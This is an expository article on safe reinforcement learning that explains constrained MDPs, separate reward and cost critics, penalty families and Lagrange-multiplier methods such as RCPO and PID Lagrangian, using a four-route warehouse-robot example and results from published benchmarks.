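# Penalised objectives with separate reward and cost value functions in safe reinforcement learning

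## Reward, cost and the limit between them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the action. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. That total is usually discounted, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. The states, actions, reward, discount and probabilities of moving from one state to the next together make up a Markov decision process (MDP).

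Safe reinforcement learning is about agents that can do damage on the way to their reward. A warehouse robot might earn a point for every parcel it delivers and, in its hurry, pass too close to the people working there. A popular way to handle this is to give the agent a second number at every step, the cost, and to limit how much cost it may run up. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies are acceptable. The problem is to

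maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]  subject to  E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

where r and c are the rewards and costs at each step and E is an average over everything random: the starting state, the policy's own choices and the way the surroundings respond. The number d is the cost threshold, or cost limit. A person chooses it. (Some papers write l, κ, δ or χ. Under discounting, a late cost also uses up less of d than an early one.)

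### Two forecasts under one policy

To act well, the agent needs to consider an action's later rewards and costs as well as its immediate ones. The reward value function Q_r(s, a) is the expected discounted future reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The cost value function Q_c(s, a) is the same expectation for cost. *SGPC* (2026) defines both functions this way, using infinite discounted sums over the same trajectories.

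Each sum has a structure that makes it learnable. Take out the first term, and what remains is γ times the same quantity one step later. That gives two Bellman evaluation equations:

Q_r(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q_r(s′, a′) ]

Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[ Q_c(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π picks there. Both lines use the same a′, so Q_r and Q_c describe the same policy. If Q_r described a fast policy and Q_c a cautious one, no single policy could achieve both values. Q_c predicts the cost of what the agent will actually do next, which may be much higher than if it acted as carefully as possible. An action can therefore look dangerous solely because the current policy behaves recklessly afterwards, and its Q_c will fall once the policy improves.

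Averaging Q_c over starting states and the policy's own actions gives the expected total cost, so the constraint is a condition on the mean of Q_c. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) states the problem as maximising the mean of Q_r while keeping the mean of Q_c at or below d. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that when reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of the merged signal r + λc equals the value of r plus λ times the value of c, for any number λ. An agent can therefore learn Q_r and Q_c separately and choose the weights for combining them later.

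### Why keep the signals apart

The obvious alternative is to merge reward and cost from the start, for example by giving one point per parcel and subtracting five per near miss. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) states that many practical applications use a weighted sum of several functions as the reward, and that there is "no systematic procedure" for tuning the weights.

If reward counts parcels and cost counts near misses, the penalty coefficient is hard to choose because the two have different units and nothing in the problem fixes the exchange rate. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper against fixed penalties in deep learning, point out that a penalty coefficient has no meaning by itself, whereas a limit is in the same units as the quantity it limits. Ray and colleagues likewise object that a designer has no way to turn a safety specification into the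 right penalty and check it before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing.

*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on camera images, includes a simple baseline that treats scaled cost as negative reward. With a good scale, this baseline had almost no cost and the highest reward of any method within the limit on the first level of one task. But scales of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 gave a wide range of trade-offs between reward and cost, and finding a good scale took slow, resource-intensive trial and error.

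Ramirez and colleagues measured how hard it is to choose a penalty coefficient on two tasks outside reinforcement learning. Searching for a coefficient that would train a network with at least half its parameters at zero took seven full training runs. On a classification task with a target of 70% for one average probability, none of twenty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude hit the target. A method that adjusts the coefficient during training hit it for fifteen of twenty step sizes on the same grid. They concede that a finer search over fixed coefficients might well have found one that works. Reinforcement learning is noisier than either task, so these numbers don't carry over directly, though noise seems unlikely to make a fixed coefficient easier to guess.

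A second reason is accountability. Outsiders can check whether a finished agent meets a limit such as "expected cost at most 10", and if a company raises the limit to 15, they can see that it has relaxed its standard. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the standard, but, as Ramirez and colleagues say, it can pass for routine tuning.

Keeping cost separate from reward also lets training weight cost more heavily while the agent is over the limit and less heavily once it is comfortably under. A reward with a fixed penalty built in cannot do this. Ray and colleagues compare reward and cost to "do"s and "don't"s, and conjecture, without testing it, that the don'ts transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

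### The case for one good reward

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue in *ROSARL* against separating reward from cost. They point out that the cost function can be as hard to write as the reward, and that adding it changes the learning objective, so off-the-shelf algorithms no longer work without modification. They add that users typically set generous thresholds, so constrained agents may still violate safety unacceptably often. They recommend putting the effort into one well-designed reward instead, and appeal to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number.

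Their remedy is to have the agent estimate, from its value function, the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes avoiding them optimal. They tested it on a navigation task from Safety Gym, the benchmark suite by Ray and colleagues, modified so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Two constrained algorithms with a cost threshold of zero and one ordinary algorithm still failed fairly often. Their agent, which uses a single reward, failed far less often and still learned the task, though with a somewhat lower return. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that uses the gap between the highest and lowest estimated state values as the penalty and adds no settings to tune.

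This is a real result, and the complaint about specification is fair. Ray and colleagues had already addressed a version of that complaint, that constraints only move the problem of stating what people want from the reward function to the cost function. They answered that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. That is reasonable, but in saying so they concede that somebody must still specify the cost somehow.

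However, the experiment covers a special case in which a collision ends the episode. An agent can then have at most one collision per episode, and the only sensible aim is to have as few as possible, so the method doesn't need a budget. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that it handles only unsafe states that end the episode and treats them all as equally bad, so breaking a vase counts the same as hitting a baby. If a warehouse robot may spend some time near people but not too much, a single reward has to encode that limit, and it is much less clear that it can.

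The reward hypothesis holds only if goals meet certain requirements, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. A small example shows how a limit on expected cost can cause trouble.

### Four actions and a limit of 10

Suppose the robot reaches a single junction once per episode and takes one of four routes. The outcome of each route is fixed, so the values below don't depend on how often the robot picks it. The limit is d = 10.

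| Action | Q_r | Q_c | Q_c at most 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | yes |
| B | 60 | 9 | yes |
| C | 75 | 11 | no |
| D | 120 | 30 | no |

A is safe but earns almost no reward. D earns twice as much reward as B, but its cost is three times the limit. C earns 15 more than B, but its cost is just 1 over the limit. If the robot must choose a single permitted action, the best is B, with a reward of 60.

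A policy may also randomise. Suppose the robot takes C with probability 8/9 and A with probability 1/9. Its mean cost is (8 × 11 + 2) / 9 = 10, which meets the limit, and its mean reward is (8 × 75 + 20) / 9 ≈ 68.9. This is almost 9 more than the reward for B, and no other mixture within the limit does better. An equal mixture of B and C, for example, also has a mean cost of 10, but its mean reward is 67.5. The optimal policy of this CMDP therefore never takes B, the best single action within the limit, and usually takes C, whose expected cost is over the limit. The CMDP allows this because it limits the expected cost of the policy as a whole rather than that of each action.

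*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an essay that draws on Altman's book, works through a two-state problem in which the best policy has to randomise. It shows that the loss from ruling out randomness can be as large as the difference between the best policy and the worst. But with a single constraint, it adds, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state.

The same fact is awkward for the single-reward view, because an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. If reward and cost are merged into one fixed score, each of the four actions gets one number, and either one action scores highest or several tie. The mixture can be optimal only if A and C tie, but then always taking C, at a cost of 11, scores just as well as the 8/9 split, so maximising the score doesn't ensure that the robot stays within the limit.

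According to the essay, randomising is often "hard to sell", because a system that chooses at random is difficult to explain or hold to account. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem harder to solve. Checking whether there is a deterministic policy that satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems. Whether the mixture is a good choice also depends largely on what the cost measures. If the cost is electricity, the bill reflects the average, and taking route C most of the time is sensible. If it is people's exposure to a dangerous machine, the quiet trips on route A do little for those who meet the robot on route C.

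Wachi and colleagues list seven common formulations, including stricter limits such as a limit on expected cost at every step, a limit on total cost that must hold with probability 1, and a limit on cost at every step that must hold with probability 1. Even B might fail a probability-1 limit, because its Q_c of 9 is an average and could come from a route with a cost of 0 on nine trips in ten and 90 on the tenth. Checking Q_c for each action is stricter than checking its mean over the policy, but it doesn't guarantee that any single trip will stay within the limit.

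For this reason, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, criticise CMDP methods for keeping agents safe only on average, and aim for safety at all times. Their work builds on reachability analysis, a tool from control theory. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys a version in which the value of a state is the worst future violation rather than a sum of costs. Many small violations then count the same as one, so this approach is better suited to preventing any single violation, such as going over a cliff edge, than to keeping a total within a budget.

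In the CMDP literature the two readings of d often sit side by side. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* constrains the mean of Q_c, and also describes d as the line that divides state-action pairs into safe and unsafe. Much the same happens once an algorithm has to score actions one at a time. It takes the two forecasts for an action and the threshold, and builds a single quantity to maximise, the penalised objective:

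score(s, a) = reward term, combined with penalty(Q_c(s, a), d)

A penalised objective can combine reward and cost by subtraction or multiplication. *Safety Modulation* (2025), for instance, leaves the reward unchanged while the expected cost, Q_c, is within the threshold d, and otherwise adjusts it with a weight that depends on Q_c. Most penalties belong to one of four families. Linear penalties subtract an amount proportional to the cost, while hinge penalties apply only to the excess over d. Indicator penalties cancel the reward of any action whose Q_c exceeds d, and ratio penalties divide or scale the reward by predicted cost.

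## Learning the two value functions, and the errors they make

Q_r and Q_c are averages over possible futures, most of which haven't happened, so the agent estimates them with two neural networks called critics. A third network, the actor, represents the policy, and training shifts it towards actions that score well on the critics' estimates.

The critics learn from transitions, which the agent stores after each step as records (s, a, r, c, s′) of the state, action, reward, cost and next state. Off-policy algorithms can reuse records from earlier versions of the policy, so they need far less interaction with the environment than on-policy algorithms, which learn only from records collected by the current policy.

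### One training update

Suppose the warehouse robot sets off along route C. Its first step brings a reward of 5 and a cost of 1 and takes it into a corridor. Later, a training update draws this record from storage, asks the current policy for an action a′ in the corridor, and computes a target for each critic:

y_r = r + γ Q̄_r(s′, a′)

y_c = c + γ Q̄_c(s′, a′)

The bars mark target networks, which are slightly outdated copies of the critics. If they predict a further reward of 70 and a further cost of 10, and γ is 1 for simplicity, the targets are 75 and 11. If the cost critic currently predicts 9 for route C, its squared error is (9 − 11)² = 4, and the update adjusts the network's weights to raise the prediction slightly towards 11. The reward critic's prediction moves towards 75 in the same way. If the step had ended the episode, the targets would be just r and c.

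This is temporal-difference learning, in which the agent corrects one forecast using a slightly later one. The target contains a critic's output, so if a single network supplied both the prediction and the target, every correction would also move the target, and training could become unstable. The update therefore treats the target as a fixed number, and the target networks follow the critics slowly. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) move the target networks 0.3% of the way towards the critics at each update.

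As in the Bellman equations, a′ comes from the policy. Q-learning, an older method without a separate actor, instead uses the highest value over all next actions. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) sets out both rules and uses the policy's own action for its cost critic, which makes the critic estimate the cost of the policy the robot actually follows. If the robot is one step before the junction and its policy takes route B, its future cost is 9. A maximum over the four routes would instead give 30, the cost of always picking the worst route, and a minimum would give 2, the cost of always picking A.

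### Which errors attract the policy

Critics make errors, and optimising a policy against them favours actions whose cost is underestimated or whose reward is overestimated. Suppose two routes both have a true cost of 9, and each estimate is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low, independently of the other. The lower of the two estimates is 6 three times in four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 7.5. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but an agent that picks the route with the lower estimate underestimates its cost by 1.5 on average. For the same reason, the higher of two noisy reward estimates tends to be too high.

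In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) apply this argument to cost. Whenever the objective penalises cost, training pushes the policy towards low cost estimates, and so towards underestimates. Each low estimate enters the target for the previous step, so the bias spreads backwards and can build up. They tested this on two tasks with SAC-Lag, a common off-policy algorithm with an adjustable penalty on cost, by comparing the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the agent was poor at keeping to its cost limit.

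In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 episodes to measure the true cost and found the same bias in two on-policy algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian. So old data can't be the only cause, though Wu and colleagues argue that it makes the errors larger.

Cost estimates also need to be more accurate than reward estimates. As Wu and colleagues point out, a reward critic can be far off and still be useful if it ranks actions correctly, whereas training compares the cost estimate with a fixed threshold. In the four-route example, adding 20 to every Q_r leaves the ranking unchanged. Subtracting 2 from every Q_c lowers route C's estimated cost from 11 to 9, so an agent that picks the best permitted route switches from B to C and exceeds the limit. Adding 2 instead raises B's estimated cost to 11,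 so only A is permitted and the agent loses two-thirds of the reward.

If an agent that is still exploring underestimates the cost of a route, it will probably try the route, incur the true cost and learn from the recorded outcome. Such underestimates cause accidents during training. If the agent overestimates the cost, it stays away and may never discover the error, so too large an overestimate can leave a good route unused indefinitely.

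### Pessimism from several critics

The usual remedy is to train two or more critics from different starting weights and combine them pessimistically, taking the minimum of the reward estimates and the maximum of the cost estimates. Kwon and colleagues do both when they compute their targets.

Published methods differ on whether to take the minimum of two critics' predictions for cost. Xu and colleagues take the minimum for reward but not for cost, which they say it would tend to underestimate. In *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the minimum for both to reduce overestimation. For cost this looks like a mistake, because if two critics predict 9 and 12 for route C, taking the minimum would allow the route. Their agent nevertheless stayed within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks. Its policy also imitates recorded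 behaviour, which may help it avoid the worst errors.

Wu and colleagues use an adjustable version of the maximum. They train an ensemble of cost critics on the same data and replace the cost estimate with

mean of the critics + k × their standard deviation

If three critics predict 8, 9 and 10 for route B, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation is about 0.8. With k = 2, the estimate is 10.6, so B appears to be over the limit. As the critics' predictions converge on 9, the estimate falls to 9 and B becomes available again. With two critics and k = 1, the formula gives the larger of the two predictions.

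This margin protects the agent only where the critics' estimates differ. If all the critics learned from the same unrepresentative records, their estimates may match and be far too low. Taking the maximum doesn't guarantee protection either. Kwon and colleagues checked how often a cost prediction was at least as high as the cost of the next step plus the discounted prediction after it. With the maximum instead of the mean, this held more often in three of five environments and slightly less often in the other two.

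Gao and colleagues add pessimism differently, using a memory of states where the agent recently incurred a cost. When the agent reaches a new state, it measures the distance to the nearest states in this memory, and the closer they are, the more artificial cost it adds to the cost target. The weight on this artificial cost rises when the critic has been underestimating, falls when it has been overestimating, and fades as training goes on. Their agent broke its limits much less often than the baselines, with comparable reward.

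### Dropping the lowest forecasts

COX-Q, the algorithm in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, uses critics that predict a distribution of future cost. In one set of experiments, each of five cost critics predicts 25 evenly spaced quantiles of that distribution. The update pools the predictions of all five and discards some of the lowest. This raises the mean, which counteracts underestimation. For reward, the update discards some of the highest predictions instead.

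The first benchmark was Safe Velocity, in which simulated robots earn reward for speed but incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. The baselines were four on-policy and four off-policy algorithms, including Wu and colleagues' CAL, each run with ten random seeds. COX-Q's cost in tests quickly fell to almost zero, and its cost during training stayed near or below the cost limit.

The second was Safe Navigation, where robots must reach goals or push objects without touching hazards, with a cost limit of 10 per episode. Costs are rare there, and discarding too many predictions can suppress learning, so COX-Q kept them all and updated the policy using an average over the worst part of the predicted cost distribution. The bias in its cost estimates shrank towards zero over training, while the baselines were either too cautious or unstable, and its reward matched or beat theirs. But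 early on it also underestimated cost, and it exceeded the limit in both training and tests. The paper concludes that when costs are rare, underestimation is a bigger obstacle than the way the agent explores.

The third benchmark was SMARTS, a driving simulator, with a cost limit of almost zero. The table gives the number of collisions in 2,000 test episodes.

| Scenario | CPPOPID | SACLag | CAL | TQC-ORAC | COX-Q |
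|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 331 | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 183 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 195 | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

CPPOPID is on-policy and the others are off-policy. TQC-ORAC had slightly fewer collisions than COX-Q when overtaking, but it ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 episodes, while COX-Q never did. CAL had fewer unsafe events than COX-Q during training in all three scenarios.

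These driving results are weak evidence for discarding low predictions of cost. Each algorithm was trained only once, and COX-Q discarded no cost predictions in this benchmark. TQC-ORAC has the same type of critic as COX-Q, so the gap between them comes mainly from how they explore. The larger gap between CAL and these two fits the idea that predicting a distribution helps, but the algorithms also differ in other ways.

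### Pessimism where it is needed

Raising cost estimates everywhere can also hinder the actor, which learns from the slope of Q_c, or how the predicted cost changes with the action. If the predicted cost is high for every action, the slope flattens and no longer indicates which changes to the action would make it safer.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. The training loss raises the estimates for actions the current policy would take and lowers those for recorded actions. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* (AAMAS 2026) that this kind of critic is uniformly too cautious. They propose the Uncertain Safety Critic, which learns from stored transitions while the agent continues to interact with its environment.

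For each transition, the method estimates an uncertainty u from how strongly a small change to that transition would shift the critic's parameters. It gives the transition a weight of log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. An extra loss term, multiplied by this weight, raises the predicted cost of the recorded action relative to random actions. The pessimism is therefore strongest for transitions that are both uncertain and high in predicted cost. The method also moves the cost estimates of the most uncertain transitions towards those of similar transitions with less uncertain estimates.

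The authors tested it on six simulated control tasks against an ordinary safety critic, a conservative one and DDPG, an algorithm with no safety constraint. On CarGoal2, a navigation task with a limit of 5, the results were:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Error in the slope of Q_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 8.74 | 5.36 | – |
| Ordinary safety critic | 7.54 | 5.65 | 0.58 |
| Conservative safety critic | 8.65 | 5.28 | 1.95 |
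| Uncertain Safety Critic | 8.84 | 5.05 | 0.10 |

Uniform pessimism made the slope much less accurate and targeted pessimism made it much more accurate, which supports the diagnosis. The safety results are more modest. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations, but their similar figure for CarButton1 is relative to unconstrained DDPG. On that task, their method had more reward than the conservative critic (6.38 against 5.48) but also more cost (6.01 against 5.57), and both methods exceeded the cost limit of 5. Their method's average cost was within the limit on only two of the six tasks.

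### When the data is fixed

Learning the two value functions is harder in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and can't try new actions. Suppose the dataset covers routes A, B and C, but not D. The critics will still estimate D's reward and cost, but no data constrains those estimates. If they happen to predict a reward of 130 and a cost of 8, the policy will choose D. An agent that could drive the route would soon discover that its true cost is 30, but as Xu and colleagues point out, an offline agent cannot make that correction.

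The error also spreads to actions the dataset covers. The target for a recorded transition includes Q̄_c(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the new policy would take, which the dataset may not contain. An error in Q̄_c(s′, a′) then distorts the estimate for the recorded action. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that temporal-difference learning can turn underestimates of cost into a large bias. It uses the same mean-plus-deviation formula as Wu and colleagues, and accepts that fewer policies will then count as safe.

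Another option is to raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions directly, as Xu and colleagues do. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adjusts both critics. A generative model trained on the dataset first produces new state-action pairs. A classifier picks out the unsafe pairs, and pairs that the model reconstructs poorly count as out-of-distribution. Training then pushes the average Q_c of these pairs above one threshold and their average Q_r below another, while both critics still fit the real records. This makes the policy less likely to choose an unfamiliar action because one critic underestimates its cost or the other overestimates its reward. But the protection depends on the generator and the classifier, which learned from the same limited data.

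### Scale and the real price of cost

Even accurate critics can mislead if their scales don't match. Rewards may be in the hundreds while costs stay below ten. Networks also train more easily on targets of moderate size. PopArt, a common normalisation method, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of each critic's targets and trains the critic on (Q − μ)/σ. Kwon and colleagues also use these normalised values to train the actor.

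This changes the price of cost. Suppose the actor maximises normalised reward minus λ times normalised cost, where λ is the price. Multiplying the whole expression by σ_r and dropping the constants doesn't change which action scores highest, and it leaves

Q_r − λ (σ_r / σ_c) Q_c

The effective penalty coefficient is therefore λσ_r/σ_c. Across the four routes, the standard deviations are about 35.8 for reward and 10.4 for cost, so setting λ = 1 gives an effective coefficient of about 3.4. Route D is best with a coefficient of 1 on the raw values, scoring 120 − 30 = 90, but route C is best at 3.4, even though λ is still 1.

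Hu and colleagues divide each critic's output by its mean absolute value instead. On the four routes those means are 68.75 and 13, so equal weights on the two normalised terms would give a unit of cost about 5.3 times the weight of a unit of reward. This ratio also changes during training. If the cost estimates halve as the policy gets safer, each unit of cost counts twice as much. An algorithm that adjusts λ during training can compensate for this, but with a fixed λ the designer has less control over the trade-off between reward and cost than it seems.

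The threshold has to be on the same scale as the critic too. A normalised Q_c of 0.5 can't be compared with d = 10 until the algorithm converts it back. Discounting creates a similar mismatch, because people usually state the limit as a plain total per episode. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* converts the limit with the formula

d = d_episode × (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ))

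where T is the number of steps in an episode. This is the discounted total that results if the agent spends its budget evenly. In Safe Navigation, with 400 steps and γ = 0.975, a limit of 10 per episode becomes a limit of about 1 on Q_c. A cost critic that is wrong by 0.5 is then wrong by half the budget.

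## Subtracting cost at a price: linear penalties and the Lagrange multiplier

A linear penalty multiplies the cost by a fixed coefficient and subtracts the result from the reward. This penalty follows from the constrained problem.

### From a limit to a price

Write J_r for a policy's expected total reward and J_c for its expected total cost, which has to stay at or below d. The Lagrangian turns the limit into a charge:

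L(π, λ) = J_r − λ(J_c − d), with λ ≥ 0

λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The penalised objective subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of cost above the limit d and adds λ for each unit below it.

This is still the same problem if an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over the limit, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by increasing λ. If the policy is within the limit, a positive λ cannot lower L, so the opponent picks zero and L equals J_r. The best policy against this opponent therefore has the highest reward among those within the limit.

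For a single action, the same charge gives the penalised objective

score(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − λ(Q_c(s, a) − d)

The threshold d can influence the agent only by changing λ, so with a fixed λ it has no effect on what the agent does. Expanding Q_r − λ(Q_c − d) gives Q_r − λQ_c + λd, and the last term is the same for every action. With λ = 4, a threshold of 10 adds 40 to each of the robot's four routes and a threshold of 15 adds 60, so the ranking stays the same. Because λd is constant, it also drops out of the policy's gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the actor.

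### What each price selects

Leaving out the constant, the four routes score as follows.

| Action | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | λ = 55/9 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 12 | 7.8 | 4 |
| B | 42 | 24 | 5 | −12 |
| C | 53 | 31 | 7.8 | −13 |
| D | 60 | 0 | −63.3 | −120 |

The robot picks D at λ = 2, C at λ = 4 and A at λ = 8. D is best when λ is below about 2.4, C is best from there to λ = 55/9 (about 6.1), and A is best above that.

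No value of λ selects B, the best single route within the limit, because B beats C only if λ is above 7.5 and beats A only if λ is below about 5.7. On a graph of reward against cost, the straight line from A to C passes through a reward of about 62.8 at B's cost of 9. B earns only 60, so it lies below the line. A linear penalty can select only points on the upper edge of the graph, where no mixture of other routes earns more at the same cost. If B earned 63, it would be on that edge, and any λ between 6 and about 6.1 would select it.

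This is a defect only if the robot must stick to one route. A linear penalty can then select only C, which is over the limit, or A, which earns a third of B's reward. If the robot may randomise between routes, B isn't optimal anyway.

### Duality

With the rebate added back, the highest score is 80 at λ = 2 (D's 60 plus 20), 71 at λ = 4 and 84 at λ = 8. Each of these is an upper bound on the reward the robot can get within the limit. If a policy stays within the limit, its penalty is never more than the rebate, so its score is at least as high as its reward. The highest score at that λ must therefore be at least as high as that reward too.

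The dual problem is to find the price that gives the lowest bound. Here that price is λ = 55/9. A and C then tie at about 7.8 and the constant adds 61.1, so the bound is 68.9, which equals the reward of the best randomised policy. In a CMDP with randomised policies, the lowest bound equals the best achievable reward as long as some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. This property, called strong duality, is why searching for a price can solve the constrained problem. If the robot may not randomise, its best reward is 60, which leaves a duality gap of 8.9.

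The multiplier of 55/9 is also the rate at which reward would increase, per unit of cost, if the limit were raised slightly. But because the routes tie at this multiplier, the penalised objective doesn't determine how often the robot should take each one. The split that meets the limit has to be found another way.

### Fixed prices in practice

PPOCost, the simple penalty baseline from *HASARD*, is based on PPO, a widely used on-policy method. Its cost scale acts as a fixed λ. The table shows the cost on the easiest level of each task.

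| Task | Cost limit | Scale 0.1 | Scale 0.5 | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 9.09 | 1.64 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 92.23 | 19.13 | 6.00 | 2.12 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 50.49 | 23.06 | 6.03 | 0.03 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 41.34 | 33.23 | 24.60 | 8.55 |
| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 408.35 | 399.14 | 2.29 | 1.20 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 13.25 | 10.28 | 6.37 | 0.20 |

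With a scale of 2, the agent met the limit on five of the six tasks, but on three of those it earned almost nothing. In Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and must avoid poison, it took slightly too much poison at a scale of 1 and earned no reward at a scale of 2. In Precipice Plunge, where it has to climb down a cave without hurting itself, the limit was 50, and cost fell from 399 at a scale of 0.5 to 2.29 at a scale of 1. A finer search might find a scale that brings cost close to 50. But the agent may only ever leap or take the stairs, with no scale that gets it to do anything in between, as with route B.

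Some of the published rewards appear to be too high. On Precipice Plunge, the published reward at a scale of 0.1 is 609.65, although plain PPO, which ignores cost, earned only 243.42. The full cost seems to have been added back to the logged reward, when training had subtracted only a tenth of it. Correcting for this gives about 242. On Remedy Rush, the same correction changes the published rewards of 94.94, 57.04, 18.30 and 0.00 to roughly 50, 46, 18 and 0. The cost figures are unaffected.

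### Letting the price adjust

The usual remedy is to learn λ during training, with the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

where η is a small step size. This is the only place where the threshold enters. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under, stopping at zero.

Suppose the robot always takes the route with the highest score, and λ starts at 0 with η = 0.1. Two trips on D, each 20 over the limit, raise λ to 4. The robot then switches to C, which is 1 over the limit and raises λ by 0.1 per trip. When λ reaches 6.2, A becomes the best route. One trip on A lowers λ to 5.4, eight trips on C bring it back to 6.2, and this nine-trip cycle repeats forever. Averaged over a cycle, the robot takes A and C in exactly the proportions of the best randomised policy. But at any given moment its policy is either to always take C or to always take A, so anyone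 who stops training and deploys the robot gets one of those two policies.

This case is well behaved because the robot reacts to the new price at once. A neural network needs many updates to change its behaviour, and the cost measurements may also be out of date. Suppose the robot instead responds to the price from six updates earlier. It takes D eight times in a row while the price rises to 16. After two trips on C, it takes A nineteen times, continuing long after the price drops below 6.1, and the price falls to 1. It then takes C five times and returns to D. Over later cycles the mean cost is still about 10, but the mean reward is about 54, which is worse than always taking B.

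When the agent exceeds the cost limit, the multiplier rises and the agent overcorrects. The multiplier then falls until the agent exceeds the limit again. A smaller η makes these swings gentler, but the agent stays over the limit for longer at the start.

### RCPO and its early successors

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO), Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) gave an early version of this scheme for deep reinforcement learning. They train one critic on the merged signal r − λc, so it has to relearn its values whenever λ changes. Separate reward and cost critics avoid this. They update the critic fastest, the actor more slowly and λ slowest. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the process converges to a policy that satisfies the cost limit. One assumption is that every local minimum of the guiding cost also satisfies that limit.

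Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO, which learns the penalty coefficient, on six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average motor torque. They compared it with fixed coefficients of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. A coefficient of 0.1 worked well on Ant, a four-legged robot, with a torque of 16.6% and a reward of 1,012. On HalfCheetah, however, it reduced the reward to −0.4, compared with 2,989.5 with no penalty, and on Swimmer it left torque at 32.8%. RCPO brought torque to between 15.2% and 26.7% on all six robots, slightly over the limit on three of them. But on Walker2d, the agent with no penalty was already within the limit at 24.6% and had a reward of 3,364, while RCPO had a reward of 592 and a torque of 25.2%.

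In their proof, λ changes slowly, which gives the policy time to adapt to each value. Slow updates also delay the correction when the agent exceeds the cost limit, and much of the later work tries to avoid this trade-off.

PPO-Lag, which adds the same multiplier update to PPO, shows the problem on *HASARD*. On the easiest level, its mean cost exceeded the limit by 4% to 12% on five of six tasks. *HASARD* attributes the fluctuations to the constant adjustment of the multiplier. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) treats the update as a controller, like a thermostat. The ordinary rule is integral control, which adds up past errors and so reacts late. The paper adds a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds when cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit. It keeps the integral term because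 without it a small violation could persist indefinitely.

The PID version earned more reward than PPO-Lag on all six of the same tasks, and exceeded the cost limit on three of them by at most 5%. Its results elsewhere are mixed, as the next comparison shows.

### CSPO: a price that depends on steepness

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, start from what they call dual lag: while λ is still small the agent behaves unsafely, and once λ has grown the agent is too cautious. They keep the ordinary multiplier and add a second charge that responds at once. Writing g for the expected cost minus d, the effective multiplier is

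λ + αw·max(0, g), where w = 1/(‖∇g‖² + ε)

Here ∇g is the gradient of the violation, so its length ‖∇g‖ measures how sensitive expected cost is to the policy's parameters. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that the correction is meant to remove in one step.

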